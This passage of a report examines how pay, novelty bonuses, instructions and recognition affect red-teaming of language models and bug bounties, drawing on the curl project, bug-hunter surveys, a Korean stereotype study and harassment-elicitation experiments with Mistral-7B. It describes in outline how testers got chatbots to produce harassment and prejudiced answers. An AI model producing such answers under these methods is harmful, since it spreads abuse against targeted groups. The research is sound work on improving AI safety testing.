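A trial at curl suggests that such a filter would be better at finding real bugs than at judging which ones are vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that uses AI to check open-source software, sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers agreed that five of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability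 it warned about.

The scanner correctly reported a problem in 41 of 45 cases but greatly exaggerated the danger. Some of the disagreement over severity arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability. No bounty was at stake, so money did not cause the exaggeration. A filter with the same weakness would reject invented bugs but let through too many trivial ones.

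Red-teaming reports are easier to screen than bug reports because a program can rerun a submitted prompt 20 times and reject the report if the answer it describes never appears, which costs almost nothing. People would still have to check at least some of the results, because deciding whether an answer is dangerous or merely odd is more like deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability.

### Careless newcomers or careless testers?

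A selection effect can lower the average quality of reports and be mistaken for motivation crowding. Suppose ten careful testers send one report each and six are valid. Careless senders then add 90 reports, of which one is valid. The share of valid reports drops from 60 to 7 percent, although the original ten check their work as carefully as before.

curl's history fits this explanation better than crowding out. It had paid for reports since 2019, and for years more than 15 percent were real. The collapse came after AI made reports cheaper to write. If payment itself had made testers careless, quality should have suffered much earlier.

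Stenberg also saw reports that were not obviously AI-written get worse, which he attributed to AI misleading their authors. He complained, too, that hunters argued at length to have minor findings treated as critical. The bounty gave them a reason to, since a high-severity flaw earned almost $5,000 and a low-severity one about $500. Their exaggeration doesn't show that they had lost interest in the work, because the money alone could explain it.

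An organiser could tell the explanations apart by tracking the same testers' accuracy over time. If their accuracy holds steady while the overall share of valid reports falls, limiting strangers to a few reports should help, and the organiser can keep paying the regulars. If the regulars' accuracy falls after payment begins, keeping strangers out will not fix that decline.

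## What testers say about money, recognition and harm

Researchers have asked bug hunters and AI testers why they send reports and why some give up, which a count of reports can't show. Their answers also bear on whether organisers can fairly ask people to test without pay, especially when the work is upsetting.

### What bug hunters value

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports three linked studies. First, 56 hunters listed everything that affected whether and where they looked for bugs. Then 159 hunters rated the importance of the 54 resulting factors. Finally, the researchers interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes.

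The analysis used only which of two factors each hunter rated higher, because averaging the ratings would have assumed that the step from "moderately important" to "very important" equals the step from "very important" to "extremely important". It gave each factor a worth. If two benefits have worths a and b, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is a/(a + b). The chance that a hunter prefers money to learning is therefore 0.191/(0.191 + 0.170), or 53 percent.

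| Benefit of bug hunting | Hunters who listed it, out of 56 | Worth | Chance that a hunter prefers money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 20 | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 16 | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career opportunities | 11 | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping others | 5 | 0.062 | 75% |
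| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 4 | 0.013 | 94% |

Bug hunters valued learning almost as much as money, even though their field relies on cash rewards. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more to them than pay. One looked for programmes without cash rewards because bugs were easier to find there. Another reported bugs whether or not anyone paid, to make companies more secure.

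Reputation's low rank is surprising, since HackerOne's managers had told Sridhar and Ng that beginners mainly want exposure. But reputation can lead to other benefits. Nine interviewees said companies do not take hunters seriously without it, and five said it brought them invitations to private programmes. Someone who wants those invitations for the money could reasonably rate money high and reputation low. A red-teaming leaderboard may therefore motivate people less if a high rank does not bring such benefits.

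Hunters learn largely from one another. Eighteen interviewees studied bug reports that companies had published, and 22 said hunters often share information, even though usually only the first to report a bug gets paid. An AI developer could cheaply help testers learn by publishing reports of flaws it has fixed. The drawback is that hunters copy published attacks. One said of such an attack that "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs".

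Hunters complained most about how companies treat them. Slow or missing replies ranked as the biggest challenge, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a company downgrading a bug's severity. Both ranked well above duplicate reports, the difficulty of finding bugs in secure systems, and stress. Sixteen interviewees recalled disputing a company's assessment, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. Two said they might keep a possible bug to themselves rather than argue about whether it qualified.

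Such disputes are probably more common in AI testing, where people disagree about what counts as harm. They may also do more damage at an unpaid event, because a volunteer who hoped to make a system safer has nothing to show for the work if nobody answers, while a bounty hunter who gets a rude reply may still get paid. Organisers should work out how many reports they can answer before deciding how many testers to invite, especially now that AI tools produce reports so quickly.

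Bounties are also an unreliable source of income. Nine interviewees mentioned uncertainty about payment, and one said that weeks without finding a bug were depressing. Four kept a full-time job for financial stability. Another thought they could earn "over 150 grand" from bounties but did not want to depend on such irregular payments. A flat wage would remove that worry, but it would also take away some of the freedom hunters valued to choose their hours and targets.

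### Who is missing

Paying anyone who finds a bug has not produced a diverse group of bug hunters. Of the 159 people who rated the factors, 147 were men and two were women. *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, by Fulton, Katcher and colleagues, describes the people who look for security flaws as mostly white and Asian men. It examines how people from marginalised groups enter the field and whether they feel accepted and supported there.

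Fulton and colleagues argue that exclusion matters because people who are shut out miss a chance at well-paid work, and because a group with similar backgrounds is likely to have the same blind spots. A bounty does little about either problem, because it pays only after someone has acquired the skills and found a bug. Two of the bounty hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed had spent years building their skills before they could compete. An organiser who wants testers from more varied backgrounds may have to pay people while they learn.

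*Summon a Demon and Bind it* draws on dozens of interviews with a different group, people who attack language models without an invitation. It concludes that the activity is non-malicious, manual and "limit-seeking", meaning that they want to see how far they can push a model. The activity depends heavily on teamwork and on what the paper calls an alchemist's mindset, a willingness to try odd combinations without knowing why they work.

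Testers in those interviews describe curiosity, play and concern about risks, and these motives may lead to different behaviour. A curious tester may lose interest once a trick works and never write it up. Someone playing for an audience may prefer the funniest failure to the most serious one, while someone worried about safety is more likely to want a fix. A $50 reward for a documented report could therefore do most to encourage the curious tester, for whom the enjoyable part is over before the write-up begins.

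These motives also affect which flaws people look for. Singh and colleagues note a contrast in the interviews between professionals, who search for ways a model can fail, and jailbreakers, who often just want it to obey them. A crowd of jailbreakers may thoroughly test a model's refusals but ignore the wrong answers it gives to ordinary users, who may be the only people able to recognise some of the harm.

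### Testing for prejudice against oneself

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul. South Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and often assume their graduates are less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini express this prejudice. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours that also included training, questionnaires and an interview.

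Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many based their prompts on their own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so the tutor asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent gossiping after an interview. ChatGPT wrote a complaint that the candidate looked shabby and lacked confidence.

Participants themselves marked 14 attempts as ambiguous, in some cases because they had asked for the stereotype too directly, and one could object that the model was only following instructions. That objection is weaker for other answers. Some rested on the assumption that regional graduates were inferior, while others described discrimination as a fact of life that the victim should overcome, advice that an outsider might well have mistaken for encouragement.

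No outsiders attempted the same task, so the study does not measure how much the participants' experience helped. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some support to the idea that it helps. In that research, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This makes members of such groups valuable for judging answers as well as for writing prompts.

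Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply between the start and end of the task. They became more conscious of other people's prejudice and less confident that others valued their group. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not clearly change. Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One of the five described a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults instead of challenging them.

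Several participants believed the chatbot's answers showed what society secretly thought of them, because the chatbot had learned from so many people's writing. An insult from an AI system may therefore hurt more than one from a stranger. Participants who succeeded in getting the model to insult them could be hurt for this reason, and some people were relieved when it refused. But one participant whose attempts all failed still felt ashamed of having tried to make the model call regional students inferior.

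Most participants nevertheless viewed the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Participants were proud of their skill, glad to discuss a subject they usually avoided, and hopeful that they were protecting others. One said that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust".

These results come from one session with 20 people, with no comparison group or follow-up. Reading abuse might have upset participants regardless of whom it targeted. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and monitored everyone else for distress. An open event without these precautions could do more harm.

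Kim and colleagues suggest counting safe answers as achievements too. Testers could then succeed without provoking an insult, and the record of what has been tested would be more complete than under ordinary bounties.

### Can organisers ask them to do it for free?

Kim and colleagues paid every participant, so their study cannot show whether people would have taken part without pay or resented not being paid. They argue that compensation should recognise participants' effort, emotional labour and experience of discrimination. The $38 payment came to between $15 and $19 an hour, but the study did not measure whether participants thought that was enough.

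Some testers might well have taken part for nothing. People who want to protect others like themselves have a reason to accept a bad offer, so their willingness is weak evidence that the offer is fair. If an organiser pays its engineers but not the testers whose experience it needs, people the system has harmed are doing unpaid work to fix it.

Turning unpaid volunteers away would be a poor solution, however, because some people want to speak about a harm without being paid. Accepting their unpaid help is different from building an exercise that depends on it. An organiser who approaches a stigmatised group for help should offer to pay, and let people decline the payment privately.

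A bounty for each prejudiced answer would reward people for continuing when they ought to stop. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who ended the session early, and one participant stopped the task with ten minutes left. Even a flat fee gives someone who needs the money a reason to hide symptoms during screening, a problem Titmuss would have recognised from blood donation.

Testing can also burden people who are not looking for prejudice against themselves. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that testers may have to think like a harasser or sex trafficker, plan what that person would do, and read the result. Acting against their own values in this way can leave testers with lasting guilt or a worse opinion of themselves, which psychologists call moral injury. There is little research on red-teamers, so much of the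 concern is based on the experience of content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after reviewing abusive posts.

Employers can offer counselling and limit exposure to harmful content, whereas volunteers depend on whatever the organiser provides. Organisers of a 2023 event at DEF CON had therapists on call and, when nobody used them, took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they do not realise they need it. Pay would not solve that problem, so organisers who pay testers still have to protect them.

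### The case for treating testing as labour

Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, wrote an essay based on studies of related work rather than new data on red-teamers. They compare red-teaming to content moderation and data labelling, jobs that technology companies depend on but often hide. Safer systems are also worth money because businesses want chatbots that behave consistently, and the first company to achieve this could capture much of the market.

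According to the essay, companies sometimes compensate outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". API credits let people use a company's models through their own software. These rewards may be fair for a security consultant looking for clients, but they are worth much less to a care worker or retired teacher who notices a dangerous answer and has no use for a reputation in AI.

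People who can afford to work unpaid are also more likely to take part. Suppose a six-hour event is open to everyone. A parent would lose $90 in wages and pay $60 for childcare to attend, while a salaried researcher whose employer counts the event as work would lose nothing. Singh and colleagues interviewed an academic who found contract red-teaming for several companies mutually beneficial, but acknowledged that it was different for people who relied on such temporary work for a living.

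Paying testers badly also creates problems. Singh and colleagues describe how Anthropic's crowdworkers saved time by repeating a request for an insulting term, changing only the group and the first letter. An industry practitioner complained that people "just want to hurry up and get paid". That may be unfair to the workers, since hurrying is a sensible response when an organiser pays little and rewards speed. Better pay for fewer attempts might produce more careful work.

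### What money could spoil

Some people worry that a company's money will influence what testers report. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Companies that pay testers can also tell them what counts as harm. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that making crowdworkers follow a company's definition erases their own values, which defeats the purpose of recruiting people with different views.

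In the clearest example from the interviews, some contracted testers did not tell a company about a safety problem because their non-disclosure agreement might then have stopped them from discussing it in public. The company therefore learned less from testers it had paid. An unpaid tester who signed the same agreement would have faced the same choice, so the problem came more from the agreement than from the payment.

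Working for free does not make testers independent either. Gillespie and colleagues note that volunteers usually need a company's permission to use its system and its goodwill to get anything fixed. Employees have good access and a secure salary but limited freedom to refuse a task or speak publicly. Whether testers can speak freely therefore depends on who funds them, who controls their access and who decides what they may publish.

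An AI policy expert whom Singh and colleagues interviewed suggested paying testers with government or charitable money. Their pay then wouldn't depend on the developer's approval, though a government or charity may have its own interests. The contract could also let testers publish their findings after giving the company time to fix the problems, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm.

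Unpaid testers may also benefit from what they learn. A community college student valued being around knowledgeable people and wanted more of the Black community to hear about such events. But a participant at an event in Tulsa thought most people there were beginners and compared the experience to giving "caviar to a baby". Organisers who offer learning instead of wages should suit the teaching to the people who come.

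Supporters also hope that public testing will give people a say in how AI develops. One student liked the idea of shifting power through open evaluation but feared that companies were "just harvesting data". Singh and colleagues share some of this concern, arguing that most events let the public criticise only finished systems and reduce what people say to training data. Even contracted testers rarely learned what companies had done with their findings.

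That weakens the civic case for unpaid testing. Volunteers have some influence over the system when they help choose what to test and can see the results, but those who type prompts for an afternoon and hear nothing more have given the company free labour, even if the invitation presented the work as democratic participation. Organisers could make the promise of influence more credible by publishing the findings with the developer's response to each.

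### How far to trust the answers

Surveys miss people who have already quit. Suppose 100 people take up bug hunting, half mainly for money and half mainly to make systems safer. Disputes and slow replies then drive out 10 of the first group and 40 of the second. Of the 50 who remain, 80 percent put money first. It would look as if payment had made people care less about safety, even though nobody's motives had changed.

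Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that their studies have this kind of survivor bias. They found most of the 159 hunters by contacting people with a published bug report, which leaves out anyone who never had one published. Unpaid projects have the reverse problem, because people who need money are likely to have left or never joined. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers are therefore a poor guide to how the wider public would respond to an unpaid invitation.

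Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Only four of 56 hunters listed protection from legal action as a benefit unprompted, but it ranked fourth out of ten when others saw it on a list. In interviews, 16 of 24 called programmes without it risky. People may take such protection for granted until it is missing, so a survey that only asks volunteers why they take part could miss something that would make them stop.

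People may also repeat reasons they have just heard. Before the task, Kim and colleagues taught participants that red-teaming makes AI safer, and the researchers believe this training encouraged a sense of mission. The training may partly explain why participants later said they were protecting others.

Finally, money can be an important motive even if higher pay changes people's behavior only a little. Bug hunters ranked money first, but the total number of bugs reported to Google rose only modestly when the company paid more.

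Organisers could get better evidence by asking everyone at registration why they joined, then contacting those who quit or never submitted a report. They should pay people to reply, because anyone who left because the work paid too little is unlikely to explain why for free. Akgul and colleagues did not pay their survey respondents.

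## Controlled experiments on red-teaming language models

Testers' own accounts cannot show how they would have worked under a different offer, but experimenters can find out by assigning offers at random. So far, the main experiments with people who look for errors in AI systems have varied what the organisers paid for, but not whether they paid.

### Rewarding confident mistakes

Before chatbots were common, Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost tested paid error-hunting with a system called "Beat the Machine", which they described in a 2015 paper. The machine was a classifier, a program that sorts web pages by, for example, whether they contain hate speech. People on Mechanical Turk looked for pages that it would sort wrongly, and they earned more the further off its prediction was. Suppose the reward is proportional to the error, and a tester finds a page with hate speech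 that the classifier gave a 5 percent chance of containing any. The tester earns 95 percent of the maximum reward. If the classifier had given it a 45 percent chance, the tester would earn 55 percent.

A company can also check a classifier by reviewing a sample of its decisions, but the sample will contain few confident errors if they are rare. The paid testers found more errors than the usual methods, and many more confident ones. The errors they found also tended to belong to whole groups of pages that the classifier missed, rather than being isolated cases.

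Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost compared paid hunting for errors with sampling, not with unpaid hunting, so volunteers might have beaten the samples too, and the experiment does not show how much the money contributed. The experiment does support paying more for worse errors when a program can calculate how bad an error is. For a classifier, that takes one subtraction, but a chatbot's answer has no single correct value to subtract from, so an organiser needs another way to score it.

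### A bonus for novelty

Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter, who had proposed paying testers more for novel findings, tested the idea in two experiments in April and July 2025. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis before each experiment. Their early draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025), describes part of the design, and Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports the full results.

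They recruited 521 people in April and 554 in July through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see harmful material. Each held three conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it produce harassment, on any subject and by any method. Most finished in about half an hour. The chatbot was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model that Walter describes as having relatively loose safeguards. With a better-protected model, most people might have failed completely, leaving little difference between groups to measure.

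Within moments of each answer, testers saw a harassment score from an OpenAI program that rates text from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing). The experimenters also calculated a novelty score. They converted each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and measured its distance from the most similar earlier answer that anyone in the same group had obtained. A score near 0 meant that somebody had already obtained nearly the same answer. The comparison excluded answers from the current conversation, so testers could refine an idea without lowering their novelty score.

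The experimenters randomly divided testers into two groups, and Rehse and colleagues did not tell either about the other's terms. The harassment-only group saw one score, and the novelty group saw both. Everyone received a fixed payment plus a bonus for the best answer in each conversation:

- Harassment-only group: full bonus × harassment score
- Novelty group: full bonus × harassment score × novelty score

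Multiplying the scores meant that an answer had to be both harassing and new to earn much. But multiplying by a novelty score between 0 and 1 can only reduce the bonus, so if the novelty group did worse, low pay might be the reason. In July, the experimenters therefore changed the range of the novelty score used for pay from 0–1 to 1–2, so that the novelty group earned at least as much as the other group for equally harassing answers. If the novelty group did worse both times, low pay would be an unlikely explanation.

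Suppose the full bonus is £1 per conversation, and a tester obtains two answers. Answer A has a harassment score of 0.6 and a novelty score of 0.2. Answer B scores 0.5 on both.

| | Harassment only | Novelty bonus, April | Novelty bonus, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | £0.60 | 0.6 × 0.2 = £0.12 | 0.6 × 1.2 = £0.72 |
| Answer B | £0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = £0.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 = £0.75 |
| Bonus for the better answer | £0.60 | £0.25 | £0.75 |

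The change of range raised pay, so testers had more money at stake in July, but it also gave them a much weaker reason to care about novelty. Among equally harassing answers, one as novel as B earned 2.5 times as much as one as novel as A in April, but only 1.25 times as much in July.

### Less harassment and hardly any more novelty

Walter compared the groups by multiplying harassment scores by novelty scores, using the 0 to 1 range for both experiments. The table shows averages for the answer with the highest combined score in each conversation, along with two measures of effort.

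| | April, harassment only | April, novelty bonus | July, harassment only | July, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Messages per conversation | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Words per conversation | 130 | 111 | 136 | 150 |

The combined score was 22 percent lower with the novelty bonus in April and 19 percent lower in July, although the experimenters had predicted that the bonus would raise it. Testers paid for novelty obtained answers that were much milder and barely more novel. The comparison should have favoured them, since only they had a reason to seek answers that were new as well as harassing.

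The fall in harassment is better established than the change in the combined score. If the bonus had made no difference, gaps in harassment at least this large would have occurred by chance about one time in 200 in April and one in 60 in July. For the combined score, the chances are about one in 20 and one in 14. Neither combined-score result is conclusive alone, but both experiments found a difference in the same direction.

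Novelty scores drop as an experiment goes on, because each new answer has more earlier ones to resemble. Walter therefore also compared only the last answers in each experiment, when the pool was changing little. The novelty bonus did not improve these scores either. In April, the gap was even wider among the last 15 percent of answers, which scored 0.112 without the bonus and 0.041 with it. In July, the gap nearly vanished among the last 5 percent, which scored 0.110 without the bonus and 0.104 with it, so the bonus may have done less harm late in that experiment.

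Low effort might explain April's result, since the novelty group sent 9 percent fewer messages, but it cannot easily explain July's, when the two groups sent about the same number. The novelty group's bonuses in April were also much lower. At a full bonus of £1, they would have averaged about 7 pence per conversation, compared with at least 22 pence for the harassment-only group. The lower bonuses and more complicated task together therefore reduced the number of messages by only 9 percent.

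This difference in pay made April's novelty bonus look efficient. Each pound of bonus bought more of the combined score than in the harassment-only group because the formula paid so little. In July, when the novelty group was better paid, each pound bought less. An organiser who judged the bonus only by its cost in April could mistake lower pay for better coordination.

### Why the bonus backfired

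Walter thinks testers struggled to pursue two goals at once. An AI model sorted their methods into categories and found that the novelty group used much the same mix as the other group, but got less harassing answers with nearly every method. The novelty group also tried slightly fewer methods per conversation (about 2.8 versus 3.2 in April). Watching two scores may have led testers to carry out each method less well.

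They may also have applied the same methods to milder subjects in the hope of finding something new. July's novelty group used more positive language, which fits this explanation. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment from that of the second score on the screen, because the novelty group got both. Adding a group that saw the novelty score but earned nothing for it would show whether the score alone was distracting. July's result gives some reason to suspect that it was, since harassment fell by 22 percent even though novelty affected pay much less than in April.

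The bonus made testers' messages slightly more varied, moving them 0.2 to 0.3 percent further from the average message in their group. Testers got a low score when an answer resembled something the group had already found, which gave them a reason to change the subject. But the chatbot often answered the new messages harmlessly, and the score didn't help testers choose a new subject. Walter suggests showing them a map of what the group has found, or naming subjects that few people have tried.

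The results change when harmless answers are excluded. Among answers with a harassment score of at least 0.5, average novelty was higher with the bonus than without it, at 0.425 versus 0.406 in April and 0.419 versus 0.403 in July. The novelty group's combined score was also higher in April at three of the four cut-offs Walter tried, and in July at the strictest, 0.75. The bonus seems to have produced more failed attempts, and slightly more variety among the successful ones.

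This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the bonus may have affected which testers' answers passed the cut-off. For example, each group might have ten strong testers, who always score 0.8 for harassment, and ten weak ones, who score 0.3 without the bonus and 0.05 with it. If an analyst drops every answer below 0.1, the average is 0.55 without the bonus and 0.8 with it, although the bonus raised nobody's score. If strong testers also find more novel answers, dropping the low-scoring answers would make the bonus appear to increase novelty too.

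An organiser could still write a cut-off into the rules by paying first for harassing answers and adding a novelty bonus only for those that are harmful enough. Walter recommends something similar, and also suggests having people look for promising subjects before they try to get harmful answers. The experiments did not test either idea.

The result is a reason not to apply other creativity experiments too directly to red-teaming. In the contest to think of uses for a tin can, people rewarded for both quantity and originality did better at both, but they could be fairly sure that a sensible idea would count. A chatbot can refuse an original request, and a highly original attempt that fails earns almost nothing when the two scores are multiplied.

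### Half the testers found almost everything

Walter also ranked testers by the bonuses they had earned. In both experiments, the top half produced nearly all of the total combined score. The top half was bound to look better because the bonuses depended on testers' scores, but that alone did not guarantee such a large gap. The novelty bonus did not improve the total for either half.

An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from choosing testers well than from adjusting the bonus. A short trial conversation could identify people likely to do well. But three conversations are a small sample, so some of the top half were probably lucky, and Walter did not invite them back to see whether they would succeed again. A trial that tested only for harassment could also exclude people who are good at noticing other problems, such as the Khmer speaker who found a privacy flaw with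 one question.

Training might help the bottom half of testers. The three most common methods had average harassment scores of about 0.19 to 0.35 in April, while the most effective method scored above 0.5 but was used much less often. Testers seem to have had poor intuitions about what would work. Some methods may look effective only because people turned to them when a conversation was already going well, so an organiser should check whether teaching them improves results.

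All of these findings come from testing one kind of harm on one weakly protected model that was already old in 2025. A program judged the answers, so testers earned money for whatever it rated as harassment, whether or not a person would have agreed. Professional red-teamers might handle two goals better than people recruited on Prolific. Most importantly, every tester received money. The experiments show that a more complicated bonus can be worse than a simple one, but not whether testers would do better or worse without pay.

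### Changing only the instructions

An organiser who changes the pay often changes the invitation and instructions too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions alone. They reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. They then took the instructions from five of the exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite them for three types of harm, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions.

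The same AI model then acted as the tester. It wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five other models or versions of itself. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named a broad type of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower type | 16.1% |
| Named a narrower type and a specific example of it | 17.3% |
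| Included sample tasks or topics | 21.7% |
| Did not include them | 14.4% |
| Defined harm | 15.1% |
| Did not define it | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the target model did. In a statistical model of the results, a typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change in the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If an exercise finds few flaws of a certain kind, its instructions may be the reason.

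The findings about sample tasks and definitions are less certain. Feffer and colleagues controlled how precisely each version described the harm, but not whether it included samples or definitions, which came from the original texts. Only two of the five texts included samples, and only two defined harm, so something else about those texts could explain the differences. Definitions may also have made a model more likely to refuse. If the attacking model refused, a human tester would not have the same problem.

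Instructions with samples succeeded about one and a half times as often as instructions without them. Suppose a company gives its paid contractors a page of sample tasks, while a volunteer event only asks people to find something harmful. If the contractors find more flaws, the samples could be responsible, and an observer might wrongly credit the pay.

### How past exercises rewarded people

The review's appendix lists 12 of the 38 exercises with human testers as offering money and two as offering other rewards. The other 24 appear on neither list, which suggests that many organisers do not report what they offered. Without that information, nobody can reliably compare the results of paid and unpaid exercises.

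Among the exercises that reported pay, amounts ranged from $38 to $2,000. The Korean participants who tested chatbots for prejudice against regional universities received the lowest amount. The highest went to cybersecurity professionals, who spent ten hours trying to break into computer systems in competition with an AI agent. The difference reflects the professionals' skills and the nature of their work as well as the organisers' generosity.

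Some organisers combined money with a civic appeal. The organisers of one exercise, which Feffer and colleagues list as paid, told testers in the instructions that their contributions "could play a key role" in helping safety measures keep up with AI's abilities. The Korean study paid participants and also presented the work as a contribution to a good cause. Such exercises cannot show whether the appeal would have worked without the money, or whether the money weakened it.

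The simulations cannot settle this question either. An AI model playing a tester has no need for money, no reputation to protect and no free time to give up. Adding a promise of $200 to its instructions might change its output, but this would show how the model responds to those words, not how money motivates people. Feffer and colleagues therefore treat incentives as not applicable to the simulations, and they hope their work will lead to studies with human testers.

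### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns pay, public credit or a civic framing to people testing an AI system. Adding an unpaid group to the novelty experiments would not have been simple, because Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 an hour. People who joined Prolific to earn money would also be a strange choice of volunteers. A better trial would recruit from places where people might help for free, such as universities, libraries and citizen-science websites.

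The organisers could randomly send each person one of two invitations, one offering a flat fee and the other asking for volunteers. They would then randomly choose half of those who accepted the unpaid invitation and surprise them with the same fee.

| Group | What the invitation offers | What testers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited with pay | A flat fee | The fee |
| Surprised with pay | No pay | The fee, announced before they start |
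| Volunteers | No pay | No pay |

Comparing unpaid volunteers with volunteers surprised by pay would isolate the effect of pay on motivation. Comparing those surprised volunteers with people recruited through an advertised fee would isolate its effect on who signs up. The surprise could make people grateful, which an advertised fee might not. A flat fee is the best place to start, because a bounty would also change which work gets rewarded.

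Within each group, half the testers could read that their reports would help protect the public, while the other half read a neutral description of the same length. The organisers could also offer public credit to half of each group, chosen separately from the split over descriptions. Everyone would otherwise get the same instructions, time limit and model.

The experiment would have to measure more than the number of flaws found. The organisers would log how long people worked and which subjects they tried, including those where they found nothing. If the organisers had trained some known flaws into the model, they could calculate what share each group found. A program could rerun the prompts in each report, and judges who did not know what the tester had been offered could assess the rest. False information about tenancy law or train tickets would be a suitable subject, since testing for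 it is unlikely to distress anyone.

The analysis should include everyone who signed up, even those who never sent a message. Otherwise, if bored volunteers leave early, working for free will appear to make people more diligent.

The trial would need about 1,500 people, roughly three times as many as took part at DEF CON in 2024. Testers' harassment scores in Walter's experiments varied so much that, by a rough calculation, each of the three groups would need about 500 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. Finding out whether pay weakens the effect of public credit would take roughly four times as many people, because the experimenter would have to measure the effect of credit separately with and without pay and then compare the two.

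Paying 1,000 of the 1,500 people £8 an hour for 35 minutes would cost about £4,700. Judging the reports and finding enough volunteers would probably be harder than raising that money. Several organisers could share the work by running the same trial at their own events.

A month later, the organisers could invite everyone back for an unpaid session. If the testers who were unexpectedly paid returned less often than the volunteers, the payment would have made them less willing to test for free. They might have lost interest in the work or come to expect a fee, so the organisers should also ask those who stayed away why they did.

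## Public AI red-teaming exercises compared

Until somebody runs such a trial, the closest evidence comes from exercises organisers held for their own purposes, with prizes ranging from token awards to a $300,000 pool. In the table, "missing" means that the sources used here give no figure, although the organisers may have one.

| Exercise | Offer | Who could enter | Participants | Time | Reports | Valid findings | Harms tested | Repairs |
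|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | $7,000 in prizes | Anyone with a HackerOne account | About 30 | 1 week | Missing | 5 winning entries | Bias in cropping photos | Missing |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | Convention visitors and 220 sponsored students | 2,244 | 50-minute slots over 2½ days | 6,384 | 2,702 | 21 tasks, including leaks, false claims and bias | Missing |
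| Google's AI bounties, first year | Bounties totalling just over $55,000 | Public | Missing | 1 year | More than 150 | Missing | Security flaws and abuse | 1 report in 6 led to a key improvement |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | $24,000 in prizes | Anyone based in the US | Missing | 6 weeks | Missing | Missing | Bias in a chatbot | Missing |
| DEF CON, 2024 | $10,000 bounty pool | Convention visitors | 495 | 2 days | 200 | Missing | Flaws that the model card did not cover | Model card changed |
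| US pilot, 2024 | Missing | US residents aged 18 or over | 457 enrolled | September to October | Missing | Missing | Bad food advice, travel errors, film spoilers | Missing |
| Singapore, November 2024 | Prizes of unknown value | Experts from nine countries | 54, including 9 annotators | 4 hours | Missing | 1,335 | Cultural stereotypes | Missing |
| Singapore online, December 2024 | Missing | People in seven countries | 308 | 12 days | Missing | Missing | Cultural stereotypes | Missing |
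| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 in prizes | Public | Almost 2,000 | 1 month | 1.8 million attempts | About 62,000 | 44 set tasks for AI agents | Missing |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 in prizes | Public | 464 | 3 weeks | 67,634 | 8,648 | 41 set tasks for AI agents | Missing |
| Singapore, January 2026 | Token prizes | Nominated experts from 14 countries | More than 80 | 3 hours | Missing | Missing | Leaks of protected data | Missing |
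| Gray Swan, October 2026 | $300,000 in prizes | Public | Missing | 3 weeks | Missing | Missing | Set tasks for AI agents | Missing |

The rows measure different things. At DEF CON in 2023, a valid finding was a conversation that the graders accepted. At Gray Swan, each successful attack counted, even if others had already succeeded against the same model on the same task.

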